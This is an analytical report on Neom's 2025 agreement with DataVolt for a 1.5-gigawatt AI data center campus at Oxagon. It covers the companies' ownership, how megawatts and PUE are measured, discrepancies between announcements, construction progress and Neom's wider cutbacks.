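# Neom's $5 billion agreement with DataVolt for an AI data center at Oxagon

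## Neom, DataVolt and how the size of a data center is measured

Neom, a development the Saudi state is building on the northern Red Sea coast, agreed in February 2025 to host a 1.5-gigawatt (GW) data center campus for artificial intelligence (AI). The Saudi developer DataVolt would build the campus at Oxagon, Neom's industrial city. NEOM (2025) announced at the signing that DataVolt would invest $5 billion in the first phase. The aim was to run the campus entirely on renewable power. The first 100 megawatts (MW) have been under construction since August 2026, when DataVolt and the state-backed AI company Humain launched the work.

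### The companies and their owners

"Neom" is the name of both a place and a company. The place is in Tabuk Province, in northwestern Saudi Arabia, and was announced in 2017 with a promised starting investment of $500 billion. The company that develops it is wholly owned by the Public Investment Fund (PIF), Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, Data Center Dynamics (2025) reported. Oxagon, the industrial part of Neom, comprises a port, a manufacturing district and housing on the Red Sea coast. It has become central to Neom's plans as Saudi Arabia turns to projects with clearer commercial returns, according to MEED's *Neom’s industrial pivot gathers pace* (2026). The data center is an ordinary building project on land, although some descriptions call Oxagon a floating city. MEED Projects' *DataVolt/ NEOM*, an entry in a construction database, lists the project as onshore.

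DataVolt is a private company wholly owned by Vision Invest, a Riyadh infrastructure investor. Two Saudi business families set up Vision Invest through their companies, Abunayyan Holding and Al Muhaidib Group, and Vision Invest founded DataVolt in 2023, according to Martin (2026) in *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM*. DataVolt is small for the size of its plans, with about 175 staff when its chief executive, Rajit Nanda, spoke to Mukaddam, Gray and Salter for *DataVolt*.

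DataVolt's parent, Vision Invest, is much larger, with holdings in power generation, desalination, industrial gases, district cooling and logistics. *Vision Invest*, a page on the Al Muhaidib family group's website, puts the company's assets at $107.6 billion, while Standard Bank gives more than $95 billion under management. Both figures probably count the full value of plants in which Vision Invest holds only a share, so they are a poor guide to how much cash it could put into Oxagon.

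Much of DataVolt's leadership comes from one of those holdings, the power plant developer ACWA Power. Nanda was its chief financial officer and chief investment officer. Mohammad Abunayyan, a DataVolt board member, chaired both ACWA Power and Vision Invest at the time of ACWA's 2023 annual report, according to ACWA Power's *The Board of Directors*. These leaders know how to borrow billions against a plant that will earn a steady income for decades, but they have a much shorter record in running data centers.

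Humain was not a party to the original agreement because the PIF launched it in May 2025, three months after the signing. It works on data centers, cloud computing, and AI models and applications. Press reports often call it a PIF company, but the PIF now owns only 51%. On 1 November 2026, the PIF and Aramco, the state oil company, announced that Aramco had acquired the other 49%, as reported in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Aramco Acquires 49% Stake in HUMAIN* (2026). Aramco is paying about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026 and contributing computing and digital assets, according to Abdel Azim (2026), in *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection*.

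Humain and DataVolt had already announced a partnership to develop several gigawatts of data centers, though the excerpt of the announcement at the top of Zawya's report does not link it to Oxagon. The Oxagon arrangement followed on 31 August 2026. According to NEOM's *HUMAIN partners with DataVolt to jointly develop 100MW* (2026), DataVolt will develop, finance, build and operate the facility, and Humain will contribute its AI capabilities. Neom did not disclose how the two companies divide the ownership or the cost.

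PIF owns the landlord outright and controls one of the two developers. It has announced that it also invested in ACWA Power. This shared ownership probably helps the project with land and permits, since a delay at Neom would hurt another of the fund's companies. It also makes Humain's arrival weak evidence of commercial demand, because a state fund that wants Oxagon to succeed has reasons to back it that an outside investor lacks.

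### What a megawatt measures

An AI data center is a building that houses the computing, storage and networking equipment companies use to train and run AI models. Most of the computing happens on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out very large numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Technicians mount the chips in servers and stack the servers in racks, steel cabinets somewhat taller than a person. The racks need transformers, batteries, backup power, fiber connections and a great deal of cooling equipment, because chips turn almost all the electricity they draw into heat. Neom and DataVolt call their campus an "AI factory", a marketing term for an AI data center.

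Developers give the size of a data center in megawatts because power limits how much computing it can hold. A building that can supply 100 MW to its computers can run 2,000 racks that draw 50 kilowatts each, or about 770 denser racks that draw 130 kilowatts each, though the denser racks may well do more work in total. The tenant may replace the chips every few years, and each generation does more computing per watt, but the grid connection, transformers and cooling plant stay in place and limit the power the chips can use. Nanda made a similar point to Mukaddam and colleagues when he called energy "the real bottleneck in the digital age".

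Floor area is a much worse guide. Data Center Dynamics reported two other Saudi data center contracts signed in the same week as the Neom agreement. The developer Gulf Data Hub signed one worth $350 million for 163,000 square meters in Dammam and Jeddah. Its competitor Ezditek signed one for 64 MW of capacity in Riyadh that was worth twice as much, $700 million, but covered only about a third of the area, 55,000 square meters.

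A megawatt is a rate of energy use, while the total used over time is measured in megawatt-hours. A constant load of 100 MW uses 876,000 megawatt-hours in a year (100 MW times 8,760 hours). The campus's 1.5 GW is the most power it could draw at one moment, and its yearly consumption will depend on how full and how busy the buildings are.

There is an ambiguity in these figures that matters a good deal. The IT load is the power that the computing equipment alone draws. The site as a whole needs more, for pumps, fans and chillers and to cover losses in the electrical equipment. Engineers express the difference as power usage effectiveness (PUE):

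PUE = total energy used by the facility ÷ energy used by its computing equipment

A PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead. At an illustrative PUE of 1.3 (not a figure for Oxagon), 100 MW of IT load needs 100 × 1.3 = 130 MW of supply. If the site can draw only 100 MW, then 100 ÷ 1.3, or about 77 MW, reaches the computers.

Neither Neom's February 2025 release nor its August 2026 release specifies which of these its figures refer to. The difference is some 20 or 30 MW for the first 100 MW, and much more for the whole campus. At the same illustrative PUE, 1.5 GW of IT load would need 1.95 GW of power, while a site limited to 1.5 GW in total would have about 1.15 GW for computing. Anyone working out how many solar panels or chips the campus needs has to choose one reading first. IT load is the more natural guess for a company that rents out space, since that is the part its tenants can use.

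PUE is also normally a yearly average. Cooling uses the most power on the hottest afternoons, so a site with an average of 1.3 will at times need more than 130 MW for every 100 MW of computing, and engineers have to size the power connection for those hours.

Contracts can be more precise than announcements. In September 2026 Nebius, a Dutch company that rents out computing on AI chips, signed a binding agreement with a data center owner for 50 MW "of IT capacity", according to dpa-AFX's *Nebius Signs 50 MW Deal With AIB Data Centers* (2026). Three weeks later Nebius signed a preliminary agreement for up to 50 MW at Oxagon, which Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus* described as half of the first 100 MW. That is correct if both figures measure the same kind of power. If the 50 MW is IT load and the 100 MW is the site's total supply, Nebius would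 use about 65% of that supply at a PUE of 1.3.

### Leasing buildings, renting out chips and selling AI

Reports on Oxagon often describe DataVolt as selling or exporting "compute". This conflates three businesses that require different amounts of money and carry different risks.

A data center landlord provides the building, electricity, cooling and security. Its tenants bring their own servers and usually pay by the megawatts they reserve. The industry calls this colocation, or "built-to-suit" when the landlord designs the building for one tenant. Leases tend to be long, and the landlord's main risk is an empty building.

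An AI cloud provider such as Nebius buys chips, installs them in a building that it owns or leases, and charges customers to use them. In July 2026 the AI developer Reflection agreed to buy $1 billion of computing on Nvidia's newest chips from Nebius, Constantin (2026) reported in *Reflection signs a $1bn AI compute deal with Nebius*. Nebius often leases its buildings. In October it signed a letter of intent for a long-term lease on a planned campus in Rotterdam, according to Baxtel's *VOLT Data Centers*. Chips cost far more than the building around them and lose value within a few years, so a provider that misjudges demand can lose a lot of money quickly.

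Companies that sell AI services charge customers for what a model produces, such as a chatbot's answers or an analysis of a medical scan. The customers may never learn which data center ran the model.

DataVolt leases buildings. Data Center Map, an industry directory, lists it as a colocation provider with built-to-suit services. Its stated customers are large cloud companies, big enterprises and governments, most of which would bring their own equipment. The price also suggests this. Martin reported a cost of around $1 billion for the first 100 MW, or $10 million per megawatt, which is plausible for a building with power and cooling but far too little to fill it with AI chips as well. *KSA's National Service Catalogue for AI Data Centers* (2026), an investor guide from the Saudi communications ministry (MCIT), lists $130 billion alongside a target of 3 GW of AI data centers, or about $43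 million per megawatt. The ministry does not break the number down, but the gap is roughly what one would expect if the national figure includes chips and DataVolt's does not.

Some of Nanda's statements fit less well with the idea that DataVolt is only a landlord. He told Martin that he expected no trouble "getting the chips we need", and he has named Supermicro, which makes AI servers, among DataVolt's partners. A company that only leased space would leave chips and servers to its tenants. DataVolt may intend to supply equipment to some customers, or Nanda may have been speaking for the whole project, including Humain.

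Humain's plans cover all three businesses: developing data centers, offering cloud computing, and building models and applications. This is part of why the reporting is confusing. Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) describes Nebius as Humain's customer, while TradeArabia's *Humain, DataVolt join forces with Nebius for giga AI campus in NEOM* (2026) reports that Humain and DataVolt announced the agreement jointly. If the deal goes ahead in the usual form, Oxagon will lease land to DataVolt, DataVolt and Humain will provide a building with power, Nebius will fill part of it with chips, and an AI developer somewhere else will pay Nebius to use them. Only the last transaction is an export of computing in the ordinary sense, and DataVolt's rent depends on it.

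### How large 1.5 gigawatts is

Saudi Arabia had about 470 MW of data center capacity of all kinds in 2026, up from about 70 MW in 2021, according to MCIT's catalogue. The ministry also writes "500MW+" in the same document, so the 2026 figure is approximate. The full Oxagon campus would have about three times the country's current capacity. The first phase, which DataVolt and Neom currently define as 360 MW, would add roughly three-quarters to national capacity, and the 100 MW under construction would add about a fifth.

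The government's target is 3 GW of AI capacity by 2030, so a finished Oxagon would supply half of it. Saudi Arabia added about 400 MW of data center capacity in the five years to 2026, or 80 MW a year. Reaching 3 GW by the end of 2030 would take more than 500 MW a year, even on the generous assumption that every existing data center counts toward the AI target.

Humain plans 3 GW of its own by 2030, the same figure as the national target. The two should not be added together, because Humain is building inside Saudi Arabia. The 100 MW it is developing with DataVolt could be counted in Humain's total, DataVolt's and the ministry's.

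The Oxagon campus is large by international standards, but other large data centers are also planned. The Rotterdam site where Nebius may become the first tenant has a planned capacity of 600 MW, according to Baxtel's October 2026 report. Oxagon's planned 1.5 GW is two and a half times that. VOLT, the Dutch developer of the Rotterdam site, is a different company from DataVolt. Within Saudi Arabia, Humain and Elon Musk's AI company xAI announced a 500 MW data center in November 2025, according to Baxtel's *DataVolt*, which is a third of the capacity planned for Oxagon. These are all announced capacities. DataVolt and Humain are currently building only one-fifteenth of the 1.5 GW at Oxagon, which is a sixth of what VOLT plans in Rotterdam.

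## What was signed in February 2025 and what has been announced since

Most of what is known about the agreement comes from a short press release that NEOM (2025) published on 10 February 2025. The contract does not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot check the rent, the length of the lease, or what happens if DataVolt builds late or never builds. The release's wording is much firmer on some points than on others.

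### What the release commits each side to

The clearest commitment is that Oxagon "will lease DataVolt the land" and provide "infrastructure support" as part of the agreement. Neom did not give the size of the plot or say what the support includes. The support could be little more than a road and a water pipe, or it could include a power connection big enough for 1.5 GW, which would be a major project in itself.

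Neom wrote that an initial investment of $5 billion by DataVolt "will fund the first phase". It did not specify whether this covers only the buildings or also power plants and chips, and it did not claim that DataVolt already had the money. The $5 billion was probably a sum that DataVolt intended to raise, since Martin reported that Nanda was still describing the financing for the first 100 MW as close in September 2026.

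The wording on timing is less firm, with Neom saying only that it "expected" the first phase to be operational by 2028. The contract may set a binding deadline with penalties, but the release gives no indication of one.

The commitment to renewable power is even weaker. Neom wrote that "the ambition is for the facility to be entirely powered by renewable energy" and that the project "is designed to operate at net zero". DataVolt could run the campus on gas for years without breaking any promise in those sentences. The two goals also differ, since an operator can usually claim net zero while still producing some emissions, provided it offsets them elsewhere. Neom did not specify whether renewable supply would have to equal the campus's use in every hour or only over a year, and the hourly test is far harder to meet because the computers run all night.

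Neom's headline made a stronger claim than its text, promising the region's "first truly sustainable, net-zero AI factory campus". Later publicity went further. In May 2025 the public relations firm Edelman, working for Neom, offered journalists interviews with the project's executives. Edelman's *Interview Opportunity with Oxagon and DataVolt Executives on AI-Ready, Green Infrastructure* (2025) describes a campus designed to scale "while operating 100% on renewable energy", without calling this an ambition. The suggested topics included how Oxagon and DataVolt "are meeting" the demand for AI computing with renewable energy, although construction was still 15 months away.

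Oxagon gave a more careful account that spring, saying renewable sources would "ultimately" power the site, with batteries for stability and gas turbines as backup, according to MEED's *Oxagon discloses capacity of data centre phase* (2025). The turbines could burn green hydrogen "if needed".

By August 2026 the official wording on renewable power had weakened. In its release at the start of construction, Neom wrote that the facility "is expected to integrate renewable energy sources", which would be true even if the campus got only a tenth of its power from solar panels. The release also omits the phrase "net zero". The plan may not have changed, since press offices drop phrases for many reasons. But anyone who wants to hold Neom to fully renewable power has to rely on the 2025 text, which calls it only an ambition.

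Most of the rest of the 2025 release is about Oxagon's attractions, such as its access to subsea cables and cheap renewable energy. Neom did not name a customer, lender, builder, chip supplier or power company, and it didn't explain what kind of document the parties had signed. "Landmark agreement" has no legal meaning, and "will lease" could mean a signed lease or a promise to sign one later. DataVolt presumably has some right to the land by now, since it has started building there.

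### Why some accounts date the agreement to 2026

Neom and DataVolt signed the agreement on Monday, 10 February 2025, at LEAP, a technology conference in Riyadh. The date is well documented because Edelman emailed Neom's press release to journalists that day and filed a copy with the US Justice Department, as US law requires of firms that do publicity for certain foreign clients. The department stamped the copy at 1:40 p.m. that day.

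A photograph sent with the email shows Nanda at the signing with Rayan Fayez, Neom's deputy chief executive, and Abdulla Alswaha, the Saudi communications minister. It also shows Mohammad Abunayyan of DataVolt's board and Sulaiman Al-Muhaidib, the vice chairman of Vision Invest. Abunayyan and Al-Muhaidib represent the two families behind DataVolt's parent company.

The later date seems to come from a trade article. Computer Weekly's *Neom partners with DataVolt on $5bn hyperscale datacentre project for digital infrastructure* reported on 19 February 2026 that Neom "has signed" the agreement, without giving a signing date. Its quotations from Nanda and from Oxagon's chief executive, Vishal Wanchoo, are almost identical to those in the 2025 release. Its new material is mostly general comment on Saudi Arabia's approach to AI.

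Neither company appears to have announced a second signing that month. MEED Projects recorded on 12 January 2026 that bids for the main construction contract were already under evaluation, which would be odd if DataVolt had no agreement for the site until February 2026. The database lists the signing under 13 February 2025, which is three days late and probably the date of the news report it drew on.

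Computer Weekly also left out the phases and the 2028 target, so its readers could easily conclude that $5 billion pays for the whole 1.5 GW.

### How large the first phase is

Other outlets had made a similar mistake a year earlier, and the wording of Neom's release made it an easy one to make. Neom never gave a size for the first phase. The release tied the $5 billion and the 2028 date to "phase one", then in the next sentence described "the 1.5-gigawatt factory", meaning the whole campus. MEED combined the two and reported a "1.5GW first phase" that would cost about $5 billion and open by 2028. *NEOM, DataVolt to launch $5B AI factory in Oxagon* (2025), an article on the Saudi financial news site Argaam based on the same release, instead gives 1.5 GW as the upper limit of the total capacity.

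MEED's version was never very plausible. At $5 billion for 1.5 GW, the cost would be about $3.3 million per megawatt, a third of what DataVolt now expects to pay per megawatt for the first 100 MW.

Data Center Dynamics reported a first phase of 300 MW in the week of the signing, without naming its source. In April 2025, Oxagon confirmed an initial 300 MW and said that capacity would reach 1.5 GW "over time". MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) gives the current first phase correctly but still mistakenly refers to a "1.5GW first phase" in its background on the 2025 agreement.

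The plan for 300 MW may predate the Oxagon agreement. DataVolt had already committed to investing more than $5 billion in around 300 MW of data centers in Saudi Arabia, according to Data Center Dynamics, and MEED noted that the company had not specified where. Both numbers match the first phase at Oxagon. This suggests to me that DataVolt had found a site for money it had already pledged, in which case the agreement added little or nothing to its total plans.

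The fit is imperfect, though, because a nationwide pledge would presumably also have covered the separate $670 million contract DataVolt signed that same week for a data center in Riyadh.

In August 2026 Neom gave the first phase's capacity as 360 MW instead of the earlier 300 MW and did not explain the change. DataVolt may have added 60 MW to the design, or the two figures may measure different things. At a PUE of 1.2, which is plausible for a new data center, 300 MW of IT load needs 360 MW of supply, so the first phase may not have grown. MEED Projects lists the full 1.5 GW as IT load, but Neom has not confirmed that any of its figures refer to IT load.

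The more important change is in how much capacity Neom expects by 2028. In February 2025 it expected the whole first phase by then, but in August 2026 it expected only the first 100 MW and gave no date for the other 260 MW. The capacity expected by 2028 has fallen by about two-thirds, so the project has probably slipped even though the target year hasn't changed.

### From the signing to the start of construction

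DataVolt looked for suppliers and a partner in the 18 months after the signing. It agreed on a memorandum of understanding, usually a non-binding statement of intent, with the South Korean manufacturer LG Electronics for cooling equipment. Middle East AI News dates DataVolt's first partnership with Humain to November 2025.

| Date | Step | What it settled |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February 2025 | Neom and DataVolt sign the agreement (NEOM) | Land and infrastructure support, on unpublished terms |
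| April 2025 | Oxagon gives the first phase as 300 MW, on a site of 350,000 square meters (MEED) | A plan |
| September 2025 | DataVolt and LG Electronics sign a memorandum on cooling (MEED) | Intent to work together |
| November 2025 | Humain and DataVolt agree a partnership (Middle East AI News) | A plan for several gigawatts, with no site named |
| 12 January 2026 | Bids for the main construction contract are under evaluation (MEED Projects) | Nothing yet; the database expected an award within a month |
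| 31 August 2026 | Humain and DataVolt launch construction of the first 100 MW (NEOM) | Work on site |
| 7 September 2026 | Nanda gives a 13-month schedule and describes financing as close (Martin) | A target |
| 22 October 2026 | News outlets report an agreement with Nebius for up to 50 MW (Telecompaper) | A preliminary framework |
| 1 November 2026 | PIF and Aramco announce Aramco's purchase of 49% of Humain | Humain's ownership; no direct change at Oxagon |

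The Nebius agreement appears to be the latest step at Oxagon itself that the companies had announced by early December 2026.

The August announcement did the most to make the plan concrete, by adding a site and a start date. Neom called it an "expanded partnership" between Humain and DataVolt, although the earlier one had covered several gigawatts and this one covers 100 MW. Martin described the new agreement more broadly, as a partnership on DataVolt's "NEOM projects", but Neom's release ties Humain only to the 100 MW.

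The release is also unclear about how much is under construction. One passage describes the groundbreaking as the start of work on the 360 MW first phase, while the summary at the top lists 100 MW as "currently under development". The smaller number is safer to use. The release gives no cost for either, does not mention the $5 billion from 2025, names no contractor, and includes no commitment by Humain to rent space.

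According to MEED, Humain issued a tender in May 2026 for infrastructure at a separate 6 GW campus in east Riyadh. The campus is 60 times the size of Humain's project with DataVolt. If money or chips run short, Oxagon will have to compete with the Riyadh campus for them.

### Two conflicts over the first 100 MW

A week after Neom said the first 100 MW would be available in 2028, Nanda told Martin that DataVolt would complete it within 13 months, or by early October 2027. He said this would be the fastest construction of such a facility in the world. His date is three to 15 months earlier than Neom's, depending on when in 2028 Neom meant.

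They may be describing different stages. A contractor can finish a building months before a tenant has installed and tested its chips, so "complete" in October 2027 and "available" in 2028 could both be correct. In October 2026 Arab News reported that operations would begin in phases from the fourth quarter of 2027. That fits with a first hall opening soon after Nanda's date and the rest following in 2028. (The same article gives 360 MW as the project's total planned capacity, when it is only the first phase.)

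For planning purposes, 2028 is the better date. Nanda's schedule would require building at record speed, and he has an obvious reason to give an early date while he is looking for lenders and tenants. A nearby war could also delay the work. The Houthis, the Iran-backed group in Yemen, have been attacking Saudi ships and oil facilities along the Red Sea since mid-July 2026, MEED reported in October. Neom's August release doesn't mention the war or any allowance for it in the schedule.

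The companies' accounts of who will use the campus differ. Oxagon announced in April 2025 that the campus would serve "local and global demand", and MEED, reporting on the start of construction, wrote that it would serve "domestic and international customers". Nanda told Martin that DataVolt would sell all 1.5 GW abroad.

Part of this may depend on what counts as a sale abroad. If Nebius, a Dutch company, rents space at Oxagon and then sells computing to a bank in Riyadh, DataVolt has a foreign customer but the computing is used in Saudi Arabia. But if Humain uses some of the first 100 MW for its own Arabic models, that would be domestic use by any definition. Nanda's statement is the more recent and specific of the two, and it is probably a fair guide to the tenants he is looking for now. It is much weaker evidence about the other 1.4 GW, which has no announced construction date and may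 not have tenants until the 2030s.

### How to read the next announcement

In the project's announcements, "signed" and "broke ground" describe events that a reporter can check. "Will" describes a promise, which may or may not be in the contract. Words such as "expected", "anticipated", "ambition" and "designed to" commit a company to very little.

"Up to" deserves particular suspicion. The Nebius agreement is for up to 50 MW, which would still be true if Nebius took 5 MW or none. Arab News's headline said Nebius "becomes" Humain's first customer, but the photo caption said it "would become" an anchor customer, a large early tenant whose commitment helps a developer to borrow.

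The $5 billion is for the first phase at Oxagon, as Neom presented it in 2025. The 1.5 GW is the capacity of the whole campus, and the 2028 date now applies to the first 100 MW. It helps to check in the original release what each number describes. When an article combines two of them, dividing one by the other often exposes a mistake. MEED's $3.3 million per megawatt, for example, is the first-phase cost divided by the capacity of the whole campus.

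By early December 2026 DataVolt had an agreement for the land and a partnership with Humain. It had not announced several other contracts that a working campus needs: a binding lease with a tenant, a contract for power and the award of the main construction contract. Its last reported agreement on cooling was the memorandum with LG. Private companies can sign contracts without publicizing them, so some of the unannounced ones may already exist.

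The announcement to watch for is financial close, when the loans and equity are signed and DataVolt can draw on them. Lenders to a project like this normally want to see the land, power, construction and customer contracts before they release any money, so financial close would be good evidence that most of those contracts were in place. On 7 September 2026, Nanda said the financing was close, but DataVolt does not appear to have announced its completion since.

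## The site at Oxagon and what Neom must provide

At Oxagon, DataVolt depends on Neom for nearly all of the roads, power lines and water mains that a data center developer can usually find near a site in a large city. This makes the "infrastructure support" in the 2025 agreement important, but the term is vague. By late 2026 Oxagon had a working port and plenty of substation capacity, but contractors were still bidding for a major package of roads and utility networks, and the water supply was probably incomplete.

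### What exists at Oxagon

Land looks like the easiest thing for Neom to provide. Neom advertises "pre-zoned" industrial land at Oxagon, meaning its planning rules already allow industry there. The campus will stand in the city's industrial quarter, according to Arab News' *Oxagon to host one of the world's largest AI data centers* (2025), and DataVolt has broken ground.

The electrical network is also well advanced. In August 2026 Enowa, Neom's energy and water subsidiary, commissioned a substation that raised the capacity available at Oxagon to 3.15 GW, according to TradeArabia's *NEOM unit commissions 3.15GW substation at innovation city Oxagon* (2026). The headline gives 3.15 GW as the substation's capacity, but the article gives it as the total for the city. In October Enowa connected another substation to live power, according to TradeArabia's *Enowa completes energisation of primary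 substation at Oxagon* (2026).

On paper, the substations' 3.15 GW capacity is about twice the 1.5 GW the whole campus needs and 30 times the first 100 MW. But substations only pass on electricity that power plants and long-distance lines deliver to them, and other users at Oxagon will want a share. The substations make it unlikely that a missing local connection will delay the first buildings, though they are much weaker evidence that Neom can supply the full 1.5 GW.

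Water is further behind. According to MEED Projects' *NEOM*, a log of construction work at Oxagon, contractors were building the city's water transmission line in July 2025, with no known completion date. In January 2025, Neom had not yet invited bids for the main storage reservoir. The log stops in October 2025, so both projects may have progressed since. The effect of a delay would depend on the cooling design, since some systems evaporate large amounts of water and others use very little.

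Neom awarded contracts for several road interchanges in November 2024, according to MEED's *Neom awards Oxagon infrastructure deals* (2024). A larger package of roads and utility networks was still out to bid two years later. MEED's *Contractors submit final offers for Oxagon infrastructure* (2026) reported on 23 November that contractors had just submitted their final offers. It is unclear whether DataVolt's plot relies on this package. If it does, Nanda's target of October 2027 looks very tight, because even an award in January 2027 would leave the winner about nine months to build.

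The port is currently Oxagon's most useful asset. NEOM lists "project cargo" among the goods the port handles, the shipping term for large or heavy items such as transformers and generators. These are difficult to move long distances by road, so a port next to the site is an advantage.

Accounts differ on how complete the port is. EnterpriseAM's *Saudi Red Sea push gives Neom port a practical trade function*, which summarizes a Financial Times report, describes it as fully operational with room for 1.5 million standard containers a year. Neom says that is the capacity of a new terminal due to open in 2026, so EnterpriseAM has probably treated the working port and the new terminal as one. DataVolt can most likely manage without the terminal or the planned freight railway. Neom was still seeking a designer for the railway in September, according to MEED's *Neom tenders Oxagon freight rail design*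 (2026).

Workers also need housing. Early in the project, Neom awarded contracts to house 30,000 workers, according to a news summary posted by KAUST, a Saudi university. Cuts elsewhere in Neom have probably emptied many of those beds, though some camps may be too far from Oxagon for a daily commute. Permanent staff will need proper homes, and the first ones at Oxagon Village, the city's residential district, were due by the end of March 2026, according to MEED's *Neom tenders Oxagon village residential work*. A data center employs few people once it is running, so a delay to these homes would be a minor problem.

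### Earlier data centers in Neom

Neom already has a data center, though Martin reported that DataVolt's will be the first there. Tonomus, Neom's digital subsidiary, opened a telecommunications center at Oxagon in July 2023 with a data center that provides private cloud services within Neom, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Tonomus launches data center in Saudi's Neom city*. *Tonomus*, an entry in the industry directory Baxtel, lists the data center as operational. The site covers 18,000 square meters including offices, about a twentieth of the area planned for DataVolt's first phase.

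The narrower claim in the title of W.Media's *DataVolt and HUMAIN break ground on first AI data center in NEOM* (2026) seems correct. DataVolt's data center would also be the first large one in Neom to serve outside customers.

Neom had tried to build data centers before. In October 2021 it announced a $500 million joint venture with Ezditek, the Saudi developer that later won the Riyadh contract described above. Neom was to own 51%. The venture, later named ZeroPoint DC, planned three data centers with a capacity of 36 MW, according to Data Centre Solutions' *ZeroPoint DC hyperscale data centre to support cognitive technologies ecosystem*. The venture already had a tenant, the American software company Oracle, which wanted to offer cloud computing from Neom.

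In May 2023 Oracle's chief information officer said the company's Neom cloud region would go live "soon" (Cabral, 2023, *Oracle's cloud region in Neom to be online 'soon'*). In August 2024, when Oracle opened a region in Riyadh with a different host, it still described the Neom region as "planned". If Martin's sources regard DataVolt's data center as the first in Neom, Oracle's has presumably never opened.

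ZeroPoint is a discouraging precedent. It had a well-known tenant, a fairly small design and Neom as its majority owner, but still missed its dates by years. Nebius's preliminary agreement for Oxagon is, if anything, a weaker commitment than Oracle's looked in 2021. DataVolt is ahead in one important respect, since it has started building.

### What Neom has cut

Neom was a far broader project when ZeroPoint was announced. Its centerpiece was The Line, a pair of mirrored skyscrapers meant to run 170 kilometers inland from the coast. By April 2024 planners were reportedly cutting the first stage to 2.4 kilometers, according to MEED's *Neom officially cancels The Line tunnels contracts* (2026). On 29 December 2025, Neom cancelled a tunnel contract in which the South Korean builder Hyundai E&C had a $483 million share.

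Next, in January 2026, the government announced that the ski resort, Trojena, would not be able to host the 2029 Asian Winter Games, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Endgame 2030*. Parametric Architecture reported that Neom then ended a $4.7 billion contract with the Italian builder Webuild for dams, a lake and a hotel there, with about 30% of the work done.

*Saudi’s NEOM halts work on The Line until after 2030* (Martin, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Neom put off further work on The Line and its Red Sea tourist resorts until after 2030. Neom also cut its 2030 population target to at most 100,000; executives had once envisioned 1.5 million. By October the government was quietly shelving a $2.5 billion World Cup stadium planned for The Line, according to a Reuters report in Gulf Times, *Saudi Arabia quietly shelving NEOM Stadium, one of 2034 World Cup venue* (2026).

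Yasir Al-Rumayyan, the governor of the PIF, denied in April that any projects had been cancelled, although Hyundai had told its stock exchange in March that Neom had cancelled its contract. Al-Rumayyan may mean that a project is not cancelled as long as Neom intends to return to it one day, but a contractor or tenant would be unwise to rely on that definition.

Neom's budget for 2026 to 2030 sets aside 60 billion riyals ($16 billion) to pay contractors for terminated agreements and 40 billion riyals ($10.7 billion) for new development, according to Semafor's *Saudi's NEOM faces $16 billion bill to cancel NEOM contracts*. Most of the development money is for Oxagon and utilities. Martin's May report gives a figure of about $3 billion for Oxagon alone. Both figures could be right if utilities account for most of the difference, since Neom's power and water networks also serve areas outside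 Oxagon.

Oxagon has survived largely because it can earn money soon. Saudi Arabia has run budget deficits for years and has missed its foreign investment targets. A port collects fees from every ship, and a data center brings in a developer who pays for construction. The war with Iran strengthened the case for Oxagon by closing the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet from the Persian Gulf, and pushing trade toward the Red Sea.

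### Whether Neom will finish its part

Neom may run out of money for pipes and roads because it expects to spend more on cancellations than on construction. The government's finances also worsened during 2026, with the Finance Ministry forecasting a wider deficit and a 3.6% fall in economic output, Gulf Times reported. Contractors who saw Neom abandon signed work may charge more for the next job or ask for a larger share of the payment upfront.

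The other reading is that DataVolt is better off with a smaller Neom. Oxagon no longer competes with a 170-kilometer skyscraper for cash, engineers and management time. The remaining plan is also much more conventional. Oxagon most needs substations, pipes and roads, which Saudi contractors know how to build. The two substations that Enowa brought into service after the May cuts fit this reading well.

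The second reading seems more likely to hold for the first 100 MW. The campus is Oxagon's best advertisement to other tenants, its early needs are modest, and abandoning it would embarrass both Neom and Humain. The risk described in the first reading is greater for the remaining 1.4 GW. Much of that capacity would need infrastructure late in the current budget period or after it, and Neom has already shown that it will drop a flagship project when money is short. Saudi Arabia's finance minister, Mohammed al-Jadaan, said in 2025 that the government would defer or cancel announced projects "without blinking", according to Martin.

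The roads and utilities package is the most useful sign to follow of whether Neom is falling behind, because contractors submitted final offers in November. If Neom has not awarded it by the middle of 2027, or splits it into smaller pieces, money is probably tight. A further delay to the new port terminal, continued silence on the reservoir, or a cut in the 40 billion riyals for new development would also suggest that Neom is falling behind. If DataVolt orders large numbers of generators for everyday use, or trucks in water after the buildings open, it has probably stopped waiting for Neom's networks.

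Foreign contractors' filings may reveal trouble before Neom does, because companies such as Hyundai and Webuild have to tell their shareholders when they lose a large contract. But these filings can also be slow. Hyundai's came about ten weeks after Neom cancelled the work.

### Oxagon and the state's land clusters

DataVolt could have built elsewhere in Saudi Arabia. The government has reserved land for AI data centers near existing power, water and fiber networks, and it gives priority to five "superclusters". The table compares what MCIT offers there with what DataVolt has at Oxagon.

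| | State land for AI data centers (MCIT) | Oxagon |
|---|---|---|
| Land | 50 plots covering more than 80 square kilometers; the five superclusters range from 3 to 24 square kilometers | 0.35 square kilometers for the first phase |
| Power capacity | About 12.8 GW, spread across the grid | 3.15 GW for the whole city (TradeArabia) |
| Power connection | Temporary supply in about 6 months; full connection in under 30 | Substations in service; no announced date for the campus's full supply |
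| Water | Approval of a treated-water connection in 11 weeks | Transmission line under construction in July 2025, with no completion date (MEED Projects) |
| Permits | Land in under two months, then two more for a building permit | Construction under way |

The ministry's numbers are promotional and not fully consistent. In the same catalogue, it promises a "time to market" of 10 to 24 months, which is hard to reconcile with a wait of up to 30 months for full power.

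Both places have plenty of land. At the density of DataVolt's first phase, 12.8 GW of data centers would fit on about 15 square kilometers, less than a fifth of what the state has set aside. Power will run out long before land does, so a developer should choose between the sites mainly by how soon and how reliably each can supply power.

Oxagon has a good case on speed. A developer who applied for a state plot when DataVolt broke ground and waited the full 30 months would get a grid connection around the end of February 2029, after the 2028 target for the first 100 MW at Oxagon. Oxagon also offers the port, seawater for cooling and a landlord whose parent fund controls Humain. Its distance from Riyadh matters less if DataVolt does sell all its capacity abroad.

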